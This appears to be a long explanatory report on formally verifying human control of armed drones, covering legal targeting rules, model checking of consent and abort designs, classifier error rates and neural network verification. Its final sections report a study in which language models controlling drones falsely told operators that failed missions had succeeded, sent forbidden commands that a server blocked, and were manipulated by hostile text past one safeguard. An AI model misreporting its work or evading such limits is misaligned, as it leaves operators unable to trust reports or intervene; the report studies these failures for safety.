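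The prototype showed that a program can apply such rules in the intended order if it is given true statements about the scene. The governor permits an attack only if seven conditions hold: someone has authorised lethal force, there is a military necessity, someone has assumed responsibility, the drone has identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition applies, an obligation applies, and the expected harm is acceptable. This part would be easy to prove correct, because these yes/no conditions have only 128 combinations, and just one permits an attack. But the demonstration gave no evidence that a real drone could supply true statements, and Arkin's team called accurate target recognition a major assumption of the research. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman "You have to ask them" when asked whether the Department of Defense intended to use the architecture.

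### Legal tests as formulas

The governor's table of acceptable harm is a crude version of the proportionality rule. A more systematic attempt is by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022). They designed a hypothetical targeting system around the legal tests that commanders apply when they plan an attack. For each possible attack *x*, the system estimates the military advantage MA*ₓ* and the incidental harm to civilians IH*ₓ*. Three of the tests then become formulas:

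- Proportionality: an attack is legal only if IH*ₓ* / MA*ₓ* ≤ *p*, where *p* is the highest acceptable ratio.
- Harm minimisation: the system selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage.
- Choice of target: if two targets offer about the same advantage, it selects the one whose attack would cause less harm.

An attack must pass these tests, comply with weapons treaties and meet the commander's goal, expressed as a minimum advantage. The system then ranks the remaining attacks.

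Writing the law this precisely makes mistakes easier to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.5, the commander requires an advantage of at least 50, and there are three options.

| Option | Advantage | Harm | Ratio | Proportionate? | Lowest ratio? | Meets the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb now | 80 | 20 | 0.25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small missile now | 60 | 9 | 0.15 | Yes | No | Yes |
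| Wait until the target has almost left | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes | No |

No option passes every test, so the system doesn't attack. The law would probably allow the small missile, because commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage, as Kwik and colleagues themselves point out. The problem disappears if the system first discards options that don't meet the goal and then looks for the lowest ratio. An engineer could find this fault by searching for cases where a lawful and useful option exists but the system selects nothing.

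Setting the numbers is a harder problem. Kwik and colleagues suggest that people score possible outcomes on values such as military advantage and civilian life, and that a machine-learning model then learns to predict those scores. They divide the system into a "cognitive" part, which may use opaque neural networks, and a "reasoning" part, which applies the legal tests explicitly. Engineers would check the first statistically and the second by formal and legal verification. The division is sensible, but a proof about the second part only shows that the system compares the scores correctly. The treaty gives no value for *p* and no scale for weighing a destroyed radar against a dead child. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) develops the design further, but the targeting system is still hypothetical.

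Brutzman and his co-authors avoid such calculations. In 2022, at a symposium of the artificial intelligence association AAAI, they presented an ontology that extends the mission constraints they had developed for vessels at sea. It assumes that the mission plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities. They say software can then prove that no possible run of the mission breaks a constraint and that at least one run might succeed.

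These proofs don't cover how a vehicle recognises that it is about to break a constraint, which developers have to describe separately in text and diagrams. The ontology language also doesn't assume that different names refer to different things. If a mission may have only one commander and the records list two, the software may infer that both names refer to the same person instead of reporting an error. The group was exploring another language to avoid such problems.

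### Which rules become good properties

Almost any rule can be written as a formula if a variable stands in for the difficult part, so the table also lists what someone would still have to judge.

| Rule | Possible property | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Place | No attack outside the marked area | Whether the area is suitable |
| Time | No attack after the deadline | Whether the situation will stay the same until then |
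| Protected sites | No attack that would damage a listed site | Whether the list is complete and up to date |
| Authorisation | No attack before a named person has approved it | Whether that person knew enough |
| Surrender | No attack on a person labelled as surrendering | Whether the person's behaviour means surrender |
| Doubt about status | No attack if confidence is below a threshold | Which threshold is right, and whether the confidence score is reliable |
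| Proportionality | No attack if harm divided by advantage exceeds *p* | The harm, the advantage and *p* |
| Feasible precautions | No attack before a list of checks is complete | Whether other checks were feasible |

Rules on place, time, listed sites and authorisation depend on facts that a satellite receiver, a clock or a database can supply. People make the difficult judgements in advance, when they draw the area or compile the list, and those judgements can be wrong, as the outdated data on the school in Minab suggest.

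In the formulas for surrender, doubt, proportionality and precautions, the variable is itself the legal conclusion. A soldier who lowers a rifle may be surrendering, reloading or too badly wounded to hold it. The ICRC (2026) warned in August that weapons that target people endanger wounded, sick and surrendering combatants, and could violate the rule against giving "no quarter", which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, Arkin's algorithm notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. This instruction is correct, but it helps only if the drone can detect the surrender or the wound.

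### The duty to verify a target

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the modern rules on attacks, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into four tasks:

1. gathering information about the target
2. assessing how reliable the information is
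3. deciding whether the target is a military objective in law
4. confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other tasks concerned

He calls the last task individuation. With a Harpy, the operator decides before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. The weapon then detects a signal, compares it with its library and confirms the target. This delegates only a modest task to the weapon, because the signal the seeker measures also defines the category, and the Harpy strikes as soon as it confirms a match.

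Sari contrasts this with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets in camera images. The aircrew normally assigns each bomb a target, but he imagines a version that searches an area for mobile air defences and artillery at unknown positions. It would classify vehicles by learned visual features, rank them and track the selected target until impact. More of the duty would fall to the machine, and the result would depend on how well those features match the legal category.

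Much of this duty is difficult to express as a fixed rule. It concerns a particular object, so knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the vehicle in the picture is a launcher and not a lorry. The duty also continues until the attack. A British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere. An engineer could require that no attack begins unless the last verification is under five minutes old and the weapon has tracked the object continuously since. That covers part of the duty, but five minutes may be too long for a person on foot and needlessly short for a bunker.

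"Feasible" is harder still because, according to Sari, it depends on the risk to friendly forces, competing demands for reconnaissance aircraft and which weapons are available. Suppose the rules require confirmation from two sensors. If a third drone is idle nearby and nothing is urgent, the law may require the attacker to use it too. If the unit is under fire, even using a second sensor may not be feasible. A fixed list of checks will therefore sometimes require less than the law does and sometimes more.

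States also disagree on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, which an engineer could write as a probability above 50%. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is "substantial", and the United States requires an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. These three standards have no obvious numerical value. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the necessary certainty depends on what the attack would gain and how much harm a misidentification would do. Arkin's governor allows a different threshold for each mission, which is better than a single number, but someone sets it before the mission begins.

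### Forbidding every doubtful case

The ICRC, which reserves the legal assessment of attacks for people, also argues that a target profile cannot anticipate the endless variety of human behaviour in war. On this view, even a formula with well-chosen numbers would be the wrong thing to rely on. Formulas may also change the law in practice. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that military AI is making the open-ended rules on targeting more mechanical. If officers get used to a certain value of *p*, they may come to treat it as the definition of "excessive".

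Sari replies that the treaty specifies who must fulfil the duty but not which tools they may use. A machine that holds fire when its confidence is too low applies the legal presumption for cases of doubt. He adds that if only people may make the legal decisions, and must make them before activation, no autonomous weapon can be lawful, because there is no specific target to verify at that point. The ICRC doesn't accept that conclusion.

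His argument is strong for a weapon searching a busy road but weaker for one searching an empty sea. A commander with good grounds for believing that every radar in an area is hostile has equally good grounds for believing it of whichever radar the Harpy strikes. Checking a whole category can therefore cover its members if the setting is simple enough. Sari also accepts that the law requires human involvement when people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine. He reports near universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and that current AI cannot make the judgements it requires.

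Engineers can also avoid defining lawful attacks at all. They can choose a much smaller set of attacks that are clearly lawful and make the machine refuse everything else. For example, lawyers could agree that the software should permit only attacks on warships with no other vessel within ten kilometres. In Arkin's table, military necessity at level 1 has a similar effect, because it forbids any collateral damage. At that level the governor would have refused to bomb the convoy as long as every option endangered the taxi.

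The weapon must forgo every attack in *L* but outside *S*. Sari considers weapons that disengage at any sign of danger to civilians and concludes that this would severely limit their military use. Avoiding harm to civilian property would be even harder than avoiding harm to civilians, since roads, fences and parked cars are almost everywhere. An enemy who learned the rule could protect a convoy by parking a taxi beside it. Refusing to fire can also lead to deaths if the weapon is defending a ship or a camp.

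A conservative rule also depends on good perception, because a badly trained classifier may be confident and wrong. Conservative rules are therefore most useful where few civilians are present and the weapon can recognise the exceptions. In those settings, following them sacrifices little that a commander needs.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Someone has to decide whether such a rule is conservative enough before a military uses the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its state parties to review each new weapon and determine whether its use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". The treaty doesn't explain how. According to SIPRI's 2021 study, good practice is to start early, involve several disciplines, rely on empirical evidence and, if possible, test the weapon independently.

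States disagree about whether the duty also binds states outside the treaty. The United States set up its own reviews in 1974, three years before the protocol, but in 2021 relatively few states were known to review weapons regularly. The elements adopted in Geneva in September 2026 also mention legal reviews. In the United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, said that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations. Reviewers also have to work with unsettled law. SIPRI (2023) found that how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons remains partly unclear or disputed.

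A review judges a weapon for its intended use. Kwik and colleagues give the example of the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israeli cities in 1991. The attacks drew wide condemnation, but the same missile might pass a review if its designers meant it only for places without civilians. Reviewers could likewise make the assumptions behind a proof, such as the absence of civilian vessels, conditions of the weapon's use.

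Model checking could also supply evidence that tests can't, such as a proof that the control logic never permits an attack outside the marked area. A counterexample would give reviewers a specific circumstance to examine, and engineers could rerun the check after each software update. Measuring how often the sensor mistakes a lorry for a launcher would still take statistical tests in realistic conditions. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if nobody can understand or predict what it will do, and a proof about a filter that acts on an opaque classifier's output would not necessarily resolve that concern.

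Arkin's more recent work, funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, suggests how to combine these kinds of evidence. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues start from the claim that a weapon "acts ethically". They say that nobody can prove this directly, so they break it into smaller claims until observations can support each one. This is called an assurance case, and a model checker's result could support one of the small claims, such as "the weapon never fires outside the kill zone". Much of their evidence would come from simulating many variants of a mission, and they reuse the convoy beside the hospital as an example.

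The result is a readiness score. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum defined by a military lawyer, and higher numbers mean a percentage improvement on that minimum. If the scores are averages over many variants, a good score could hide a single unlawful attack, so reviewers would also need to see the worst runs.

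## A worked example: checking when an armed drone may fire

Reviewers can follow every run of a small enough model by hand, which makes it easier to judge how much a proof about a weapon shows. The armed drone in this example and all its numbers are invented.

The drone has a time window of ten minutes to search a marked zone. Time runs in steps of 2 seconds, so the window covers steps 1 to 300. At each step the operator can send a consent, send an abort or do nothing. A classifier, the software that labels objects in the camera picture, nominates every object it labels as a lawful target. The drone may fire at a nominated object only if it holds a consent, is inside the zone and is within the time window. One consent covers every object the classifier nominates while the consent lasts.

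### Permission to fire

The firing rule becomes the property

□(fire ⇒ consent ∧ zone ∧ window)

which requires that whenever the drone fires, it holds a consent and is inside both the zone and the window. For this check, the engineer can let consent, zone, window and nomination each switch between yes and no at any moment. These four variables have 16 combinations. The drone can hold fire in all 16 but can fire in only one, so the model has 17 reachable states, and the property holds in all of them. The proof covers every flight path and every order of messages, because the model excludes none.

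Published models of this kind are much larger. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (Abeywickrama and Ramchurn, 2023) models two teams of people and drones searching a disaster area, with eleven agents including the planning software and the surroundings. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn checked 31 formulas with MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. The model had about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states, but the check took under ten seconds because MCMAS represents large sets of states compactly instead of listing each state.

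Under one of their rules, a failing drone that must crash into either a public car park or a hangar full of the team's own equipment needs a commander's authorisation to choose the hangar. MCMAS printed a counterexample in which the commander refuses, and Abeywickrama and Ramchurn use it to explain to the engineer why the drone may not crash there. For a weapon, a refusal should not count as a violation. The model should instead be checked for the property that no attack happens without authorisation, which should hold whether the operator agrees or refuses.

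### A drone that never fires

A programmer might want the operator to consent separately to each object, and so make the drone delete any stored consent whenever the classifier nominates an object. But the classifier nominates the same object again at every step, so the drone deletes each new consent as soon as it arrives. As a result, the drone never fires and therefore passes the permission check.

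Computer scientists call such a proof vacuous. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software for AI agents, describes how they learned to detect the problem. In 2001 Beer and colleagues published an efficient method for finding formulas that pass only because their "if" part is never true. Kupferman and Vardi generalised this in 2003 to any formula with a part that doesn't affect the result. Commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuous proofs.

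An engineer can do the test by hand. If we replace "consent ∧ zone ∧ window" with something impossible, the property becomes □¬fire, which means that the drone never fires. If this passes as well, the original proof was vacuous. The engineer therefore submits □¬fire in the hope that the checker will refute it. For the drone that works properly, the checker prints a run such as

no consent, outside the zone → consent arrives → drone enters the zone → classifier nominates an object → drone fires

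For the faulty drone, □¬fire passes, and the engineer knows to look for a mistake.

This run is weaker evidence than the proof, because the model lets its variables change freely and so may allow runs that the real drone can't produce. For example, if someone has swapped the zone's latitude and longitude, the drone may never be inside the zone, but the model can still set "zone" to yes. The same freedom strengthens a proof that something never happens, because the proof has to cover those extra runs too. The engineer would need a model that includes positions, or a test flight, to find the swapped coordinates.

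### Taking consent back

In the permission property, "consent" means a consent that the drone holds on board, even if the operator has since changed their mind. In Design A, a consent stands until an abort arrives. Messages can take up to two steps, and at each step the drone reads any new message before it fires. It ignores messages older than the latest one it has read, so a delayed consent can't undo a later abort. The operator does not consent again after aborting. The engineer now wants to prove that no shot follows an abort:

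□(abortSent ⇒ □¬fire)

The model checker refutes this with the following run.

| Step | Operator | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Has already consented | Holds the consent, inside the zone |
| 5 | Sends an abort | Still holds the consent |
| 6 | Waits | Fires at a nominated object |
| 7 | Waits | Receives the abort and deletes the consent |

The shot at step 6 satisfies the permission property, and the drone's log would contain a valid consent. If an enemy cuts the link at step 5, the abort never arrives. The drone can then keep firing until the window closes after step 300, almost ten minutes later.

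The disaster-team model could not have revealed this fault unless it also modelled the radio link. One of its formulas requires a drone to be on standby in the next state after a commander orders it to stop. MCMAS's modelling language makes every agent's actions visible to all the others at once, and Abeywickrama and Ramchurn themselves question how realistic that is.

Design B keeps the abort but adds a time limit. The operator's station stamps each consent with the current step, and the consent lapses three steps later. A consent from step 4 permits shots only in steps 4, 5 and 6. Three steps last 6 seconds, so no shot comes more than 6 seconds after the last consent. This is true even if the link is cut, because the drone doesn't need a message to stop firing. The limit applies only to firing, so a missile already in flight may still hit something later.

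Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed time-limited permissions for computers that keep local copies of shared files. A lease gives its holder certain rights for a fixed term, so a lost message can delay the system but can't leave a computer relying on an outdated copy for longer than the term. They calculated how much of the term the holder can use:

usable time = max(0, term − delivery time − clock allowance)

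If a consent has a term of 6 seconds and a delivery time of 4 seconds, the drone has 2 seconds to use it. If the designers allow 1 second for differences between the clocks, the drone has 1 second.

To be sure the drone can always fire, the operator would have to send a consent at every step, or 300 times in ten minutes. A designer would probably provide a switch that sends one every 2 seconds while the operator holds it down. The operator could easily stop the drone by releasing the switch, but holding it down is poor evidence that they are considering each target. If each consent lasted longer, the operator could send fewer and give each more thought, but the drone could also keep firing for longer after losing contact.

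In *A Lease based Hybrid Design Pattern for Proper-Temporal-Embedding of Wireless CPS Interlocking*, Tan, Wang and colleagues used leases to control equipment that can injure people. In one case, a surgeon operates on a patient's windpipe with a laser. The ventilator must pause before the laser fires, because the oxygen could ignite, and it must restart before the patient suffocates. Each device returns to its safe state when its timer runs out, even if it receives no command. They proved that this works for any pattern of lost messages if the timers meet certain constraints. Database systems often combine leases with a way of undoing mistakes, but Tan and colleagues point out that a patient's death can't be undone. The time limits therefore have to prevent the harm, as they would on an armed drone.

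Design B also assumes that the drone and the operator's station have synchronised clocks. In the model both use the same step count, so the checker can't find faults caused by a difference between the clocks. If the drone's clock is 4 seconds slow, it can fire up to 10 seconds after the last consent. A fast clock is less dangerous because it only makes the drone reject consents that are still valid.

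Tan and colleagues avoid this problem because each device starts its own timer when it enters the risky state. The drone could similarly start counting when a consent arrives, but the delivery time would then add to the 6 seconds. If delivery took 4 seconds, the drone could again fire 10 seconds after the operator sent the consent. An enemy who delayed the consent by a minute could cause the drone to fire more than a minute after the operator sent it.

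### What the operator can guarantee

All these properties describe what the drone does. Human control also depends on what a person can make happen, which alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2008) describes ATL as a newer kind of temporal logic, for systems in which several agents act at once. Older temporal logics can state that something happens on every run, and some can also state that it happens on at least one. In Design A, some runs have no further shot after a consent, for example because nothing comes into view, but this doesn't mean that the operator can prevent a shot.

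In ATL, an engineer can write

⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ □¬fire

This formula is true if the operator has a strategy that prevents every shot from now on, whatever the other agents do. In the drone model, those agents include the link, the enemy and the classifier, so the strategy has to work even in the worst case the model allows. *ATL\*AS* (2025), which presents a tool for checking such abilities, defines a strategy as a function that assigns an action to every possible history. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) explains that the double brackets can also contain a group of agents with a joint strategy.

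The table shows how soon the operator can guarantee that there will be no further shots.

| Situation | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has never consented | At once | At once |
| The drone may hold a consent and the link works | Two steps after sending an abort | Three steps after the last consent |
| The drone may hold a consent and the link is cut | Only when the window closes | Three steps after the last consent |

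Design B gives the same guarantee with or without a link. An abort that arrives quickly may stop the drone sooner, but aborting can't improve the worst case. If an operator consents at step 4 and aborts at step 5, the abort is guaranteed to arrive only by step 7, when the consent lapses anyway.

To stop the drone in Design A, the operator must notice a problem and send an abort over a working link. In Design B the operator only has to send nothing, so an operator who faints stops the drone as reliably as one who decides to. However, a true ATL formula only means that a strategy exists, so it can hold even if the operator keeps the switch held down out of habit and never uses the power to stop the drone.

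Abeywickrama and Ramchurn wrote their own rules on authority, which they call "controllability", in one of the older logics. Under one rule, a drone rejects a commander's request for manual control while it is avoiding another aircraft or its battery is too low. In ATL terms, the commander has no strategy in those states that secures manual control at the next step. The exception may be sensible for an unarmed drone that is about to collide with something. But if a designer applied it to the stop command of an armed drone, the drone could keep firing while it avoided an aircraft.

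The operator's view may also be late. If the video takes up to two steps to arrive, a child who runs into the picture at step 3 may not appear on the operator's screen until step 5. Even if the operator aborts at once, a drone built to Design A can fire at step 6. *Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) describes research that treats such delays as incomplete information. It reports that algorithms can decide whether a controller can keep a system out of unsafe states despite a given delay. As *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) notes, a controller that succeeds with one delay also succeeds with any shorter one. Engineers can therefore concentrate on the longest delay they expect.

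### What the operator can tell apart

In Design B, an operator can stop every shot without any information by sending nothing. Choosing which targets to hit requires telling them apart. Suppose the classifier has nominated an object that may be a tank or a bus. An operator who could always distinguish the two would have a strategy that guarantees the right result, which is to consent for the tank and withhold consent for the bus. If both look the same on the screen, the operator has to make the same choice in both cases. Consenting risks hitting a bus, and refusing risks letting a tank escape. The operator can then guarantee that the drone never hits a bus only by never consenting, which means the drone never fires.

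Researchers call this strategic ability under imperfect information. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) mentions a weaker, "objective" version, in which a strategy only has to succeed from the actual situation. If the object is a tank, the operator has the objective ability to destroy a tank and spare the bus, because consenting would achieve this. But the operator can't know that the object is a tank, and would also have consented if it had been the bus. A standard for human control should therefore require a strategy that works in every situation the operator can't rule out.

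MCMAS can also check statements about knowledge. An agent in the model knows a fact if it is true in every state that the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. With K for "the operator knows", an engineer could check

□(fire ⇒ K lawfulTarget)

This property fails if the drone can fire at an object that might be the bus. It comes closer to informed consent than the permission property does, but the engineer has to decide which situations the operator can distinguish. If the engineer assumes a perfectly attentive operator with a clear picture, the model will include knowledge that real operators don't have.

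Imperfect information also makes checking much harder. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) lists two questions to settle before checking an ATL formula: whether each agent knows everything about the system, and whether the agents need to remember what has happened. With perfect information, checking time grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. No efficient general method is known for checking with imperfect information and no memory.

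If agents have imperfect information and remember everything, no algorithm can solve every case. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves this by showing that such an algorithm could also decide whether any program runs forever, which is impossible. Engineers can still solve particular cases, and they can work out the tank and the bus by hand. But an operator who watches an object for several minutes relies on memory, so a realistic model of a human operator may need the hardest version of the problem.

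### How many nominations are right

The classifier's error rates determine how often the operator is shown a bus that the classifier mistakes for a tank. Suppose the drone's camera picks up 1,000 objects during the mission, of which 20 are lawful targets. The classifier finds 95% of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. On average, these rates give the following numbers.

| | Nominated | Not nominated | Total |
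|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other objects | 19.6 | 960.4 | 980 |
| All objects | 38.6 | 961.4 | 1,000 |

The classifier labels almost 98% of the objects correctly, but only 19 of its 38.6 nominations, or about 49%, are right. Other objects are so common that the 2% it wrongly nominates outnumber the 95% of lawful targets it correctly nominates. If the operator holds down the switch throughout and the drone fires at everything the classifier nominates, more than half the shots are at objects it may not attack. The permission property still holds, because each shot has the operator's consent and is fired inside the zone and within the window.

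The result depends heavily on the share of objects that are lawful targets. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were lawful targets, the same classifier would make 190 right nominations and 16 wrong ones, so about 92% of its nominations would be right. A manufacturer could therefore test the classifier honestly on a range full of tanks and still mislead buyers about how it would perform in a town. For 95% of its nominations to be right with only 20 lawful targets, the classifier could make only about one false alarm among the other 980 objects, a rate about twenty times lower than the 2% assumed here.

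An engineer can add to the model whether each object is really a lawful target and check □(fire ⇒ lawfulTarget). If the classifier in the model can make mistakes, the checker finds a counterexample in which the classifier nominates a bus and the drone fires at it. If the engineer assumes that every nomination is right, the same software passes the check. PRISM, which the Liverpool group used for an unreliable sensor, could calculate how often wrongful shots occur, given the two error rates and the share of lawful targets in the area.

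A careful operator who had to approve each nomination could improve these figures. If the operator refused three-quarters of the wrong nominations and approved all the right ones, 4.9 wrong nominations would remain, and almost 80% of the approved attacks would be on lawful targets. But with 38.6 nominations in ten minutes, the operator would have only about 16 seconds for each, and would be tempted to agree because of automation bias.

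### Putting the results in front of planners

The people who set a drone's zone, window and consent rules are unlikely to read temporal logic. *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that the US Air Force Research Laboratory built into a control station for several drones. Planners assemble a requirement from ready-made English words and phrases and click on a map to add places. The tool converts the requirement into temporal logic, and the model checker NuSMV tests the planned flights against it. The check uses a simplified model in which aircraft turn instantly, as they did in the Liverpool group's first model of two converging aircraft.

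Six people tried the tool on a mission in which three drones escorted a convoy through a city. Their comments were generally positive, but they sometimes found the requirements' wording hard to understand and wanted more feedback from the model checker. Hughes and colleagues recommended that the tool explain where and how a plan breaks a requirement. For the armed drone, the four-line run from Design A would show a planner why an abort had failed, which the word "violated" would not. The planner could then ask for a better link or a time limit on consent.

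Rothwell and Patzek (2019), in *An Interface for Verification and Validation of Unmanned Systems Mission Planning*, compared planning with and without such a tool. Planners who used it made more accurate plans but took longer, and their perceived workload did not differ. The extra time probably matters little for a mission planned the day before, but it matters more if the situation changes and the planner has only minutes to adjust the zone.

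Translating from English can also hide the weakest part of a proof. A planner might enter "the drone fires only at lawful targets". The simple model's only variable for this is the classifier's nomination, so the tool would have to translate "lawful target" as "nominated object", and the plan would pass. A more accurate sentence on the screen would be "the drone fires only at objects that the classifier labels as lawful targets", preferably with the expected share of mistakes beside it.

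## Drones that run on learned software: checks outside the model

The software that labels an object as a lawful target is usually a neural network. It passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic, using thousands to billions of numbers called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Some experimental drones also use a large language model, a much bigger network that can turn plain language into commands for the drone. Neither kind of network runs on hand-written rules that a model checker could analyze. Engineers can try to prove properties of the network itself, or they can put ordinary software around it and prove properties of that software.

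### Why networks are hard to check

A model checker needs an exact property to check. "The drone fires only inside the zone" is exact once somebody has entered the zone's coordinates. "The network labels a picture 'tank' only when it shows a tank" is not exact, because nobody can write a formula that picks out every picture of a tank, in any weather, from any angle and half hidden by a tree. If somebody could, the drone could use that formula instead of the network. Plain-language orders are no easier to turn into exact properties. Leahy and colleagues point out that we expect human decision-makers to act reasonably, but that what is obviously reasonable to a person is very difficult to write down as requirements.

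There are also far too many inputs to search. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each value can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. A person could hardly tell any of these pictures apart.

### What a proof about a network can cover

Neural network verifiers check a set of inputs without listing each one. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), they try to prove that a stated property of the output holds for every input in the set, or else find a counterexample. Many calculate with ranges of values. Suppose part of a network subtracts *y* from *x* and replaces a negative result with zero. If *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* is between 0.5 and 0.7, one calculation shows that the result must be between 0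 and 0.1 for all the infinitely many values in those ranges.

The calculated range can also be too wide. If *x* and *y* are both between 0.4 and 0.6 and always equal, the result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the ranges gives an upper limit of 0.2. It may then fail to prove a claim that is true. The verifier can split the ranges into smaller pieces and try again, but in a large network the number of pieces grows very quickly.

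The method works best if the inputs have a clear meaning. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest between verifiers on 25 sets of problems. One set has 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid hitting another. Each network has about 13,000 parameters. Its only five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, so engineers can write properties about situations such as a distant, slow intruder. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took days and some never finished, whereas the contest allowed about two minutes for each.

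For pictures, the property usually checked is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every picture that differs only slightly from a given one. In one set of problems, the networks have about 70,000 parameters, and each colour value may change by one brightness step. A proof of local robustness shows that faint noise won't change the label. It doesn't cover the same object from another angle, and if the network mistakes a bus for a tank, the proof may only show that it makes the same mistake on slightly different pictures.

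Another set comes closer to what users care about. A second network draws pictures of a car ahead from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. The verifier tries to prove that the estimated distance is close to the distance used to draw the picture. But a proof would cover only pictures the second network can draw, which leaves out some of what appears on real roads.

Network size still severely limits verification. The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, but *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of hidden behaviour that attackers plant in networks, puts the practical limit for proving that such behaviour is absent at roughly 10 million. Above that, verifiers run out of time or produce ranges too wide to be useful, so they cannot verify any current language model. General software verifiers, which examine a network as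 program code, do worse. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), they solved less than 10% of the problems that contained whole networks.

### A language model as an untrusted commander

If nobody can prove that a language model gives safe commands, engineers can assume that it might give any command at all. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, built a system on this assumption at the University of California, Irvine. They call the language model an "untrustworthy commander" and leave safety to software that it can't alter. A mission goes through four steps:

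1. A person describes the mission in plain English.
2. The language model, which runs on the ground or in a data centre, chooses from 98 functions, such as taking off or flying to a point.
3. A program called DroneServer checks each request against limits on altitude, speed and position, including a geofence, a boundary the aircraft may not cross. If the checks themselves hit an error, the program blocks the request.
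4. The autopilot on the aircraft carries out approved commands and keeps the aircraft stable.

The language models typically took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per turn, but there was no upper limit on how long a turn could take, so Ramos Silva and Burke gave them no task with a strict deadline. The checks typically added about a tenth of a millisecond.

The study scored 1,037 trials with 22 language models. Of these, 1,010 were simulated flights, and 27 used two small quadcopters in a netted cage about six metres across, with a safety pilot who could cut the motors by radio. The verdicts came from flight records, not from the language models' own reports.

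One mission was to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the geofence. In the 110 main trials, the language model declined 48 times and sent a forbidden command 62 times. DroneServer rejected the command in all 62 cases, and no aircraft left the permitted area. With an older server that had no geofence, aircraft left the area in 9 of 30 trials. The limits that the language model could not change held in every trial, both in simulation and in the cage.

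One safeguard depended on the language model's cooperation, and it failed when hostile text had manipulated the model. Ramos Silva and Burke want to replace it with a step on a channel that the model can neither read nor write, such as a button for the operator. Human consent on an armed drone would need a similar channel, because if consent reached the weapon only through a language model, there would be no independent evidence that a person had given it.

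The 62 refusals are good evidence, but the destination was always far beyond the boundary, so these trials didn't test commands near the edge. Ramos Silva and Burke wrote all the tests themselves. They also found and fixed defects in the safety checks, and they have not formally verified the checks. The geofence is two-dimensional, with a separate altitude limit. A command from other software on the same network would bypass DroneServer.

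Their results on reporting matter at least as much for human control. Of the 1,037 trials, 124 failed, and in half of those the language model reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded. In 28 cases, Ramos Silva and Burke traced the mistake to a message from their own server, such as "success" when the autopilot had accepted a command but the aircraft had not yet moved. In the other 34, nothing the server sent supported the claim. One language model reported its mission complete while giving a position 1,209 metres from the launch point. An operator who believes such a report doesn't know where the aircraft is or whether to intervene. The geofence can't prevent false reports, because they break no flight rule. The status therefore has to come directly from the software that tracks the mission.

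Once Ramos Silva and Burke had repaired their server, a fixed script with no language model passed all the routine and safety missions and was faster than the language models. The researchers conclude that a script is the better controller for any task that is fixed in advance. The language models were useful for open-ended tasks. In one, they had to find the nearest hospital on a map service, fly there and return, and they succeeded in 37 of 51 trials.

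### Small monitors around large programs

Aviation engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. A simple monitor watches a complicated function that nobody can fully verify, and a simple recovery function takes over if the monitor detects danger. DroneServer has no recovery function and relies mostly on refusing commands. Refusal is enough for a drone that can safely hover where it is, but not for one already flying towards the boundary.

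Suppose a monitor checks a drone's position every two seconds. The drone flies at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It may cover 40 metres before the next check and another 50 while braking, so the monitor must act at least 90 metres before the boundary. An engineer can prove that this margin is enough, provided the speed and braking figures are right.

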